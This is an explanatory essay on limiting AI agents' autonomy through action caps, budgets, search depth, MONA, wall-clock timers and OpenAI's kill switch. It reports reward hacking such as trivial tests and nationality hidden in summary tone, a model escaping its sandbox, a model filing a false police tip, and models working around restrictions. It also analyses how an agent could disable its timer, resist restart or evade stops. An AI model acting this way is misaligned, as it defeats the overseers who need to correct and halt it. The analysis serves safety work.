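The regulatory proposal closest to a pooled budget comes from Takayuki Osogami of IBM, whose *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) addresses risks of human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. Some existing rules depend on how much computation developers used to train a model. Osogami considers that insufficient for agents whose ability comes largely from reasoning and searching while they run. Regulators can't easily monitor the state of the world for danger either, because nobody knows exactly which signs to look for. They can monitor an agent's actions more easily, because developers choose which actions are available and the agent can record the ones it takes.

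His simplest rule extends the limit one action at a time. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk, regulators may treat sequences of T actions as low-risk. The agent may then take up to T actions in a row before a person has to intervene. When several agents work together, regulators would look at a graph of all their actions and how they depend on one another, so splitting a job among ten agents doesn't multiply the number of actions allowed. A graph of N actions is acceptable once all graphs of N−1 actions have proved to be very low-risk.

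A developer would submit three things to the regulator:

- a description of the actions the agent may take by itself;
- the maximum length of an autonomous sequence, with an explanation of how the developer counts it;
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as past performance and test results.

The hardest part is getting evidence that sequences of a given length are safe. An agent with 20 possible actions has 160,000 sequences of four actions and about 10 trillion of ten, so nobody can test them all. Regulators would have to generalize from the sequences that agents have taken. Danger may also appear suddenly as sequences get longer. If breaking into a supplier's account takes six actions that are harmless separately, every sequence of five could look safe. Osogami adds a margin by requiring very low risk at one length before inferring low risk at the next, but whether that margin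 is large enough depends on the task.

The limit also resets after human intervention. An agent with a limit of 20 that gets one approval a day can take 20 actions every day. This is the N × d bound again, where N is the number of approvals and d is 20. The limit caps the total number of actions only if someone also caps the number of approvals, and it protects people only if the approver reviews the whole history, not just the latest 20 actions.

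Osogami admits that the unit of counting is flexible. A developer might count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not individual words or reasoning steps. That seems sensible, but the developer defines both the actions and the measure of length, so it could count everything involved in "procure" as one action.

He partly answers this by requiring that each permitted action be acceptable when the agent takes it alone in ordinary conditions. He adds that an agent whose actions are too open-ended for anyone to check is not ready for deployment. It would be much harder to show that "procure" is safe than that "send a message to an approved supplier" is. The requirement therefore pushes developers to keep actions small, but only if the regulator is willing to reject broad ones. A rule that named the smallest external effect as the unit of action would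 leave less to negotiate.

In arguing against limits on computation, Osogami also acknowledges that an agent may search for a good sequence of steps and then train its language model to perform the whole sequence in a single step, which takes less computation. This can undermine a limit on actions too. If the agent used to send 20 emails with 20 tool calls and now writes one script that sends them all, the count of tool calls drops from 20 to 1. A counter where the effects leave the system, such as at the mail server, would still record 20 messages. His proposal withstands this objection if it counts actions there, but fails if it counts the model's own steps.

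Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, without a common controller or any messages about what they are doing. He suggests that an agent could track its own actions and shut down at the limit, perhaps because its objective includes the limit. An outside counter seems preferable. Ye and Tan distinguish telling an agent its remaining budget, which it may ignore, from using a monitor that halts it regardless. They cite research in which language models often exceeded tight budgets they had only been told about.

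### Budgets in a ten-day run

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce agent that has limits at several levels at once. The agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning, while a person checked in once a day. It has seven levels, from a tool call that takes seconds to a goal that takes a week. Each level keeps a short file that summarizes the level below, so the most capable model never has to read raw output.

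The system's main planner, called the driver, works in "ticks". In each tick, a clock wakes the driver, which reads the files, decides what to do and gives work to other sessions. It then writes down the new state and how long the clock should wait before waking it again, and stops.

The driver therefore sets the length of its own steps. It completed 211 ticks over eight days under the clock, about one every 55 minutes. With a day between ticks, 211 ticks would have taken seven months. Jobs can keep running between ticks, so a cap on ticks would limit operating time only if the designer also set a maximum interval.

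The actual limits are elsewhere:

- Jobs have time limits.
- Each experiment has a cap on resources and a rule, written in advance, for stopping early.
- A watchdog program restarts the driver when it fails, but halts it after repeated restarts.
- The whole run had a cap of 3,000 GPU-hours (an hour's use of one of the chips that train AI models), of which it used 2,215.

The experiment caps prevent one bad idea from using up the whole allowance, and the overall cap limits the total no matter how many experiments the driver starts. During the run, the driver started about 40 experiments and 438 worker sessions. A person who saw only the ticks would have missed most of this activity.

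The GPU cap doesn't fix the length of the run. At full use, 3,000 GPU-hours last less than four days on 32 GPUs and 125 days on one. An agent could also write emails indefinitely without using any GPU-hours. A budget limits operating time only if every action the agent takes uses some of it.

Monetary budgets have a similar weakness. Nijkamp and colleagues point out that how long an agent can run is its budget divided by its cost per unit of time, so moving work to cheaper models extends the run. With $1,000, an agent can run for 100 hours at $10 an hour or 500 hours at $2. The system is designed to do this. It gives work to the cheapest model that could plausibly do it and moves the work to a stronger model only after two failed reviews. As models get cheaper, the same budget will pay for longer runs.

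One safeguard in this system even makes steps longer. Workers watching a job sometimes ended their sessions before the job finished, which left expensive hardware idle until the next tick. After this happened a second time, a new software rule stopped workers from ending their sessions while they were responsible for a running job. A worker's session now lasts as long as its job, so its maximum length depends entirely on the job's time limit. The fix was sensible for reliability, and the problem didn't come back, but a developer who makes such a change has to recheck the limits at the other levels.

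The run is a single case, which Nijkamp and colleagues call an existence proof. It shows that an agent can do useful work for more than a week under several nested limits. Over the ten days, the agent asked the person 25 questions, and the person made nine decisions that the agent was not allowed to make.

### What the limits cost

Limits can do little harm when most of the activity they cut off is unproductive. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it. The pair solved 37 problems when limited to three rounds and 50,000 tokens, and 42 when allowed up to six rounds with no token limit. The limited version used 90% fewer tokens. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size.

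In another experiment with 50 logic puzzles, the same researchers found a larger difference. A model solved 70% with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, and 86% with a 90-second limit and moderate reasoning. Because the amount of reasoning also changed, the timeout alone may not explain the gap. It probably explains some of it, since 26% of attempts hit the shorter limit and 10% hit the longer one.

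A limit can also help an agent finish. In a test on writing crisis messages, one agent without a limit kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the version with a limit submitted its draft.

These tasks take seconds or minutes, and the penalty could be much larger for work whose duration varies a lot. In the earlier example, five consecutive negotiations each have a 5% chance of ending on any given day and each last 20 days on average. The table compares separate timeouts with a pooled budget for these negotiations, counting each day as one base step.

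| Limit | Longest possible run | Chance that all five finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days each | 100 days | 11% |
| 40 days each | 200 days | 50% |
| 90 days each | 450 days | 95% |
| 200 days shared | 200 days | 97% |

A timeout equal to the average duration would make the agent nearly useless. Pooling does much better than separate timeouts with the same overall maximum, because a slow negotiation can use the days left over from a quick one. Ye and Tan's system also returns what finished agents didn't use to a common pool.

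The pool alone would let one negotiation take nearly all 200 days without the top level making another decision. A 90-day timeout on each negotiation prevents that, and all five would still finish in more than 92% of runs.

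## Search depth and the value assigned to the end of the search

A fixed stride or a timeout limits how much time a five-step plan can cover, but it doesn't necessarily limit the planner's foresight, because the planner also has to score the last state it simulates. That score, the terminal value, represents everything that happens afterwards and can reflect events far beyond the end of the search.

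A planner that works from rewards and searches D steps ahead typically gives each plan the score

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(D−1) r_D + γ^D V(s_D),

where r₁ to r_D are the predicted rewards, s_D is the last simulated state and V(s_D) is its terminal value. A cap on search depth limits the number of reward terms but not what goes into V.

### A corridor with a reward ten steps away

Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor. A lever ten steps to its right gives a reward of 1 when the agent pulls it, and nothing else in the corridor gives any reward. The agent searches two steps ahead, and γ is 0.9.

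If the terminal value is zero, every two-step plan scores zero, so the planner has no basis for choosing right over left. The agent may wander until it happens to stand next to the lever.

Now suppose the agent has learned what each position is worth. The position two steps to the right is eight steps from the lever, so it is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The position two steps to the left is twelve steps from the lever, so it is worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28. The planner compares these values and turns right, although its search never reached the lever.

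The agent can learn these values from two-step searches alone. Suppose all the values start at zero, and the agent updates every position in repeated passes, using the values from the previous pass. In the first pass, the search finds the reward only from the lever's own position and the ones beside it. In the second pass, it also succeeds from two and three steps away, because it can now end at positions with nonzero values. After five passes, the nonzero values extend nine steps from the lever, far enough to make an agent at the starting point turn right.

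The accuracy of the values now limits the agent's foresight. With the lever 50 steps away, the two positions are worth about 0.0064 and 0.0042, so an error of 0.01 in either could send the agent the wrong way. With γ = 0.99, the gap between them would be about 0.024, and the same error in one value wouldn't change the agent's choice.

### Fixing the terminal value at zero

A designer can rule this out by fixing the terminal value at zero. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, did so for an agent whose goals people can change while it runs. Leaving out the machinery for changing goals, his planner works like this:

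V₀(s) = 0

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, s′) + γVₙ(s′)]

Here Vₙ(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s over the next n steps, and the sum covers every state s′ that action a might lead to. In the corridor, an agent with n = 2 has no reason to go right, but one with n = 11 goes right immediately because it can plan for all ten steps and the pull. Holtman set the limit in this paper for a practical reason, to let the agent choose an action with finite time and memory. His later short time horizon agent, whose planning world ends after N steps, uses the same kind of cut-off for safety.

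The recursion closely resembles the way the corridor agent learned its values. It limits foresight only because the planner starts again from V₀ = 0 at every decision. If a programmer saved computing time by starting each decision from the previous decision's values, the agent's foresight could grow by n steps each time, even though the search depth in the code would still be n.

A reward function can also make a planner account for events beyond its horizon. In one of Holtman's examples, an agent runs a car factory that builds petrol cars, but its owners may later want electric ones. To keep the agent from neglecting the electric-car equipment, he adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the value of future electric-car production, starting from the current state, falls below 5. With this reward function, even a planner that looks only three steps ahead and uses a terminal value of zero would avoid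 letting the equipment break during those steps, to protect production that might be years away. So a designer who wants short foresight has to check the rewards as well as the terminal value.

### Distance to a goal

The robot planners HWM and H-JEPA score a plan by how close its last state comes to the goal. This distance also works as a terminal value and needs no training to predict rewards.

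Suppose the goal is ten steps away and the search is two steps deep. The best plan ends eight steps from the goal. The agent takes one step, plans again, and finds a plan that ends seven steps from the goal. No plan reaches the goal until the agent has taken eight steps, but the goal determined every choice before then. An agent that may replan therefore pursues goals well beyond the end of any one plan, even though its search is short.

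Distance to the goal is a poor estimate of a position's value when the agent has to move away from the goal first, as the flat robot planner had to with the cup. A learned value can account for such a detour, because the agent learns from experience that a position beside a door is worth more than one behind a wall that is closer to the goal.

This difference probably matters for safety, because deceptive plans and long-term investments in new capabilities are a kind of detour. A shallow planner that uses simple distance will tend to miss such plans, while one with a good learned value may find them.

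### How much deep search adds in MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which combines a search with a learned terminal value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, needed a perfect simulator of the game's rules. MuZero instead learns its own model, which predicts only the reward, the value of a state, and which actions look promising.

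MuZero's search builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation follows promising actions down the tree until it reaches an untried action. The network then estimates the value of the resulting state, and the search uses that estimate to update the scores of all the actions that led there.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how much the depth of this tree matters. They trained MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games and control of three simulated bodies. They limited the tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left its depth unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. At the limit, the search stopped and used the learned value.

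Search depth made little difference in most of the tasks. Deeper trees helped overall in Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot (in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum), but even in Go and Sokoban a depth of two gave reasonable results. In Minipacman, a simplified Pacman game, deeper trees worsened performance.

These limits applied to search during training, and the researchers tested the resulting networks without search. In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues varied what the agent used search for. The table gives median scores across the tasks, scaled so that an untrained agent scores 0% and the full version of MuZero scores 100%.

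| Use of full-depth search | Score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step search for learning targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing learning targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both, during training only | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

An agent trained with search kept about 90% of its performance when the researchers removed search. The main exceptions were Acrobot and Go. So a developer who capped search only after training would, for most of these tasks, remove little of what the agent had learned from searching.

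A learned value is less reliable in unfamiliar states. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to a search that tries every action in turn, performance fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, which has five actions, trying each action once and taking the one with the highest value worked much worse than taking the action the network ranked first, probably because the network's estimates were poor for actions the agent rarely takes.

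*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found a similar weakness in the learned model itself. Searches that used the model without the network's preferences to guide them failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. An agent of this kind may be far-sighted only in situations that resemble its training, so its search depth is a poor measure of its foresight.

### Chess at grandmaster level without search

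Chess programs traditionally depended on deep search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to play without it. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. Their network scores each legal move and plays the best one. In effect, it searches one move ahead and relies on a learned value for the rest of the game.

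The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution had to match the entire sequence of moves.

Search still helped a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a similar design. The tournament ratings are on a different scale from the Lichess rating, which came from games against people.

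| Program | Learned value, no search | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | – |

Search raised Leela's rating by 440 Elo points, enough to score roughly 93% in a match against its searchless version. But Leela without search came close to AlphaZero with search, so a better terminal value can make up for a good deal of missing search.

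The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, on yet another scale. A network without search can also miss moves that a beginner would find. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which Leela's network could give checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture a higher one, 35.8%. A search one move deep that checked whether each move ended the game would have found the mate.

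The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained got its foresight largely from Stockfish, which searched for 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single machine. Training compressed the results of those searches into the network, so a cap on search during play does not remove that foresight.

### Planning outside the planner

A network may do some planning of its own while it computes the terminal value or proposes steps for the planner to consider. The discussion so far has left this out, treating the terminal value more or less as a number that a network looks up.

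In a forum discussion of short planning horizons, one participant objected more generally that designers know how to limit the horizon of a system's explicit planning, but that this doesn't stop its other parts from planning. The participant's example was GPT-3, an early large language model. It predicts one token at a time, so its nominal horizon is a single token, but it probably plans ahead anyway, because a rough idea of the rest of the sentence helps to predict the next word.

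The chess engine Leela provides direct evidence of look-ahead inside a network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the part of Leela that suggests moves, with the search switched off. They found that its activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its current move. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads the network's internal activity, which predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line.

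Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences the network learned in training can override its internal look-ahead when it chooses a move.

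Foresight, in the sense that matters here, requires consequences to influence a choice. A language model might look ahead without foresight, anticipating the end of a sentence to predict the next word but not choosing words to bring about a particular ending. Another participant in the forum discussion proposed a test for foresight. Developers would insert long runs of a nonsense word at random places in the training text, then check whether the model produced that word more often than its usual rate. If it did, it might be accepting a worse prediction now so that the following words would be easy to predict.

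This participant doubted that GPT-3 would behave that way, since its training doesn't reward a prediction for making later ones easier. The reply was that the training data can still favor planning, because the people who wrote the text were planning. Training a network to predict a chess program's moves can similarly favor approximating the program's search.

In a hierarchical agent, a cap on the top level's search depth limits only the search that the designer wrote. If a large neural network suggests the abstract actions and scores the final states, its outputs may already depend on predictions that extend well past the cap.

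### MONA: an overseer supplies the long view

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the combination of limited optimization and approval feedback that Google DeepMind's safety plan cites. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces it only for

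r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval. The approval estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and the overseer gives it without seeing what the action actually leads to.

This is a one-step search with the overseer's judgment as the terminal value. In the corridor, an overseer who knows where the lever is would score a step to the right at 0.39 and a step to the left at 0.31. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the one-step agent acts optimally over the whole task. If the approval reflects the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

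MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which is specification gaming that takes several steps. The MONA paper compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

The first was a version of the coding case from DeepMind's plan, with a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model writing ten tests for a programming problem and then the code. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

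In the second setting, the same kind of model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made no real difference to its decisions.

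The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. Farquhar and colleagues found that longer training horizons made this camera-blocking more common. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

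In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) extracted exact rates from the MONA team's released data and added a small trial in which a trained classifier gave the approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

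The last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

### Whose foresight is at work?

A MONA agent can pursue goals that are years away. If an overseer approves of signing a three-year contract because of the savings in its third year, training will reinforce signing it. This foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent gets no extra reward for a clever long-term strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, even if the strategy is good. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first and turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025,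 which they thought developers could still monitor and correct in other ways.

The foresight has to come from the overseer's own judgment. In another loan experiment, the team had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the resulting reward as the approval. Hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who noticed the hidden clue would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would give approval based on their prediction without knowing the reason for it.

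MONA also changes only what training encourages. An agent may still plan many steps ahead for another reason, such as a goal it picked up earlier. It also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking now, and it may even stumble on the first half of a hack because that half looks good by itself. A shorter horizon can also earn more reward than a longer one. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent loses 91.

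MONA depends on how much one step contains. If "procure" counts as a single step, the agent can carry out an entire deceptive negotiation within it, and MONA does nothing to discourage that. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and smaller, by a safe margin, than any step that could do unacceptable damage. They say nobody knows how small the steps must be for agents far more capable than people.

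## Limits on wall-clock time

A limit on wall-clock time applies to the whole run, so nobody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose the purchasing agent may run for 40 working days, and its five steps, from the survey to the review, take exactly that long. If it merges "choose", "negotiate" and "take delivery" into one step named "procure", that step still takes 31 days and leaves nine for the other two. An agent can get around a step cap by using longer actions, but doing so gains it no operating time under a wall-clock limit.

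A clock also counts time that a step counter misses, such as a month spent waiting for an email or for a manager's approval.

A wall-clock limit works only if something outside the agent enforces it, because an agent that keeps its own time may misread the clock or carry on anyway. The stop also has to cover every process the agent started. If the company switches off the agent on day 40 but not the small program that reorders boxes, the operating time continues.

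### Thinking time and running time

A five-minute limit could apply to the planner's thinking or to the whole run. Chess clocks limit thinking, since moving a piece takes almost no time. For most agents, acting takes much longer than deciding. A purchasing agent limited to five minutes of thinking before each decision can still start a negotiation that lasts all year.

A limit on thinking time restricts search depth, but not very reliably. Suppose the planner has ten options at each step and can check 1,000 plans per second. In five minutes it can check 300,000 plans, which covers all 100,000 five-step plans but not the million six-step ones. A computer ten times as fast could check all the six-step plans too. Each step can also be any length, so the absorption argument applies to a limit on thinking time as well as to a cap on search depth.

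A limit on the whole run covers thinking as well, because an agent that spends a day planning has a day less to act.

### Holtman's timer

The timer in Holtman's paper is one of three "safety interlocks", mechanisms that stop a machine under certain conditions. It is there in case the people who oversee the agent become unable to act. The other two are a stop button and an interlock that stops the agent if its planner's expected score rises above a set maximum, which could mean that the agent has suddenly become much more powerful.

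The agent has an operating mode, "go" or "stop", and the interlocks work as follows:

1. At each time step, the software sets the mode to "stop" if someone has pressed the button, if more than T_max steps have passed, or if the expected score is too high.
2. In "go" mode, the agent takes the action that its planner recommends. In "stop" mode, it does nothing.
3. Once the mode is "stop", it stays that way.

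T_max counts time steps, so it works as a clock only if every time step lasts a fixed time.

Leaving the timer out of the planning world, as Holtman does, can reverse the planner's choice about whether to disable it. Suppose an agent earns €100 a day, plans 100 days ahead, and has a timer that will stop it after 40 days. Disabling the timer would take five days of work.

| Planner's model | Leave the timer alone | Disable the timer |
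|---|---|---|
| Includes the timer | €4,000 | €9,500 |
| Leaves it out | €10,000 | €9,500 |

The planner gains €5,500 by disabling the timer if its model includes the timer. If the model omits the timer, the planner predicts that disabling it would only waste five days. The real agent will then earn €4,000 before the timer stops it, although the planner expected €10,000.

Greater intelligence would not give the agent a reason to remove its timer, because it would only produce better plans for a world in which disabling the timer achieves nothing. Holtman considers the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would want to remove the timer because it limits earnings. Holtman calls this argument compelling but wrong, because it treats two agents as one. The goal of earning money belongs to the agent in the planning world, which has no timer, and the real-world agent that has the timer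 only carries out what the planner recommends.

This reply is convincing for an agent with a separate planner that its designers control. It is less convincing for a neural network that does some of its own planning, since the designers can't be sure they have kept the timer out of that planning.

Leaving out the timer can lead the agent to start a 30-day negotiation on day 39, because it expects to be there to finish it. But an agent that knows its deadline has a reason to install something like the reordering program, which will keep earning after the agent stops. Holtman's agent lacks that reason, though it might install the program anyway to save itself work.

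### Stopping a run from outside

Holtman defines his interlocks as part of the agent's own design. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company has built separately from the research jobs it controls. The system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how a stop order takes effect. Each job sends its ID with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job may continue. After a stop order, the engine refuses all requests from that job. If Control Room goes down, the engine refuses requests from every job. A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to work because the system uses a cache to help handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

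OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write many different jobs and change them often, which makes the jobs' own code a bad place for a critical safeguard. The inference code is more uniform, and every request for model output has to pass through it.

Control Room responds to orders, but a developer could turn it into a timer by sending the order automatically at a set time. That would avoid the need to notice a problem and decide what to do, which is often the slowest part of stopping an agent. In September 2026, a model in one of OpenAI's research runs got around the internet restrictions in its isolated training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected,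 and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if staff can't dismiss the alert within another 30. So even if everything goes to plan, an agent could continue for an hour before the 35 seconds begin. Monitoring also requires substantial computation, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, puts at roughly 20% of the amount the monitored models use to produce their output. A timer uses almost no computation and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but it can't respond to one before the time is up.

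Halting a model's output doesn't stop everything the model has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the process around the model may keep running after the stop, though it can't get more output through the controlled system. An ordinary program that the model wrote earlier doesn't need more output, so if the reordering program were part of such a job, it could keep placing orders until someone ended the process or canceled its access to the company's account.

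Control Room also can't refuse requests to a chatbot that runs somewhere else, such as the one the model reached in September. OpenAI needs other safeguards for that, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several, beginning with sandboxes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI no longer connects its frontier models' training environments to the live internet.

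### How much an agent can do in an hour

A clock limits how long an agent acts, but not how much it does in that time. If the agent runs for T seconds, in c copies that each take r actions per second, the total is

T × r × c.

At one action per second, a single copy takes 3,600 actions in an hour, and 100 copies take 360,000. At ten actions per second, the 100 copies would take 3.6 million. A person who takes one action every 30 seconds, eight hours a day, would need 375 working days, or about a year and a half, to take 360,000 actions.

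Speed and the number of copies also matter for an emergency stop. At one action per second, 100 copies take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds and 900,000 in two and a half hours.

Running more copies of an agent doesn't speed up every part of a job. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, of which 10 are spent waiting for a supplier to reply. If 100 copies share the other 90 hours of work equally, the job still takes 10.9 hours, and no number of copies could finish it in less than 10. A wall-clock limit therefore restricts an agent most when it has to wait for people, deliveries or physical processes, and much less when everything it needs is on a computer, as with writing software or breaking into other systems.

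A fixed clock limit also becomes looser as hardware and models get faster. A developer who settled on one hour after testing an agent at one action per second would have to test again at ten actions per second. A pooled budget of base steps doesn't loosen, so it works well alongside a clock limit, capping how much all the copies do while the clock caps how long they take.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

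Even a very short run can have effects that last for months. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and claimed that it might have information about a case (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026).

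The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police, who had not known about the tip, called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

The damage was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and it never reached the homicide investigators. If it had, they might have spent time looking for a person who didn't exist, long after the run was over.

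Even a one-hour time limit would have done little here, because filling in a form is quick. An emergency stop would not have helped during the 72 days when nobody knew there was anything to stop. Restricting what the agent could do would have worked better. According to The Pulse of NH, Anthropic had banned the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything destructive, but its instructions did not forbid filling in and submitting a form.

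Anthropic said that in most of the other incidents it disclosed in the same report, the model had worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete its task. A model with that tendency might also try to work around a deadline, which is a good reason to enforce the deadline from outside the model.

### An agent that earns money for one day

A designer could also write the time limit into the agent's goal rather than impose it from outside. The forum discussion that produced the GPT-3 example of hidden planning began with a proposal for an agent that would maximize the money in a bank account until one day from now, and then maximize the probability of shutting itself off. Satellites or space probes would supply the time, presumably because the agent could tamper with a nearby clock.

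The proposer admitted that such an agent could do a lot of harm but expected the harm to be limited. With only a day to earn money, it would have less reason to acquire new capabilities or resist being switched off. It might make hidden copies of itself, but the copies would have the same deadline and no reason to earn money afterward.

One reply was that a shorter horizon isn't always safer. An agent that wants exactly what people want should have a long horizon, because a shorter one would make it waste resources for the sake of quick results. As the horizon shrinks, the agent's behavior gets worse at first, then improves once the agent is too short-sighted to do much damage. Nobody knows how short that horizon is, and it depends on what the agent can do. The participant who made this argument thought an extremely capable system could do great harm within hours, and that even a horizon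 of a few seconds would be risky.

This is a strong objection to relying on a one-day limit for very capable systems. It is weaker for an agent with only human abilities, since one person can rarely do worldwide harm in a day. But 100 fast copies of that agent could take 8.64 million actions in a day even at one action per second each, so judging the risk by what one copy can do can be misleading.

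Another participant objected to the second half of the goal. An agent that wants to maximize the probability of staying off has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it back on, and the most reliable way might be to get rid of everyone who could. The proposer thought this unlikely, since the agent would have much easier ways to make money and shut itself down. But an agent maximizing that probability would still have a reason to reduce even a tiny chance of being restarted. An outside timer avoids this problem because it stops the agent without giving it any goal about being stopped.

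### Starting the agent again every day

If the one-day agent makes money, its owner will probably run it again the next day. A participant in the same discussion argued that a series of such agents could behave like one agent with a long horizon, because each would earn more if the previous one had prepared a profitable trade for it. Another participant objected that Monday's agent cares only about the money it makes on Monday, and Tuesday's agent has no way to reward it for helping.

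Suppose an agent can earn €100 a day by selling. Each day, it can also spend €20 on preparations that earn the next day's agent an extra €50. An agent that only sells makes €100 every day. One that also prepares makes €80 on the first day and €130 on every later day, because it benefits from the previous day's preparations. Over 100 days, the first agent makes €10,000 and the second makes €12,950.

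An agent that cares only about today will take the extra €50 and prepare nothing, earning €150. So the second participant is right about agents that reason this way, but the first participant's point was about which agents training would produce. If developers try several versions for 100 days each and keep the one with the highest average daily profit, they will keep the version that prepares trades, even though they measured only daily profits. If they instead judge each decision by that day's profit alone, with the previous day's preparations already fixed, training will discourage preparing trades.

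A third participant suggested a measure that makes the second kind of comparison. It takes what an agent earns in the conditions its own past behavior created and subtracts the most any agent could earn in those conditions in one day.

| Agent | Earns per day | Best possible in its place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sells | €100 | €100 | 0 |
| Prepares trades | €130 | €150 | −20 |
| Prepares trades and sets a trap | €130 | €130 | 0 |

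The trap in the last row is a penalty for breaking the chain. Suppose each day's agent ensures that the next day's agent will lose €40 if it doesn't prepare a trade in turn. Skipping the preparations then earns €110 instead of €150, so even an agent that cares only about today will continue. The participants doubted that an agent limited to trading stocks could set such traps, but one with more options might.

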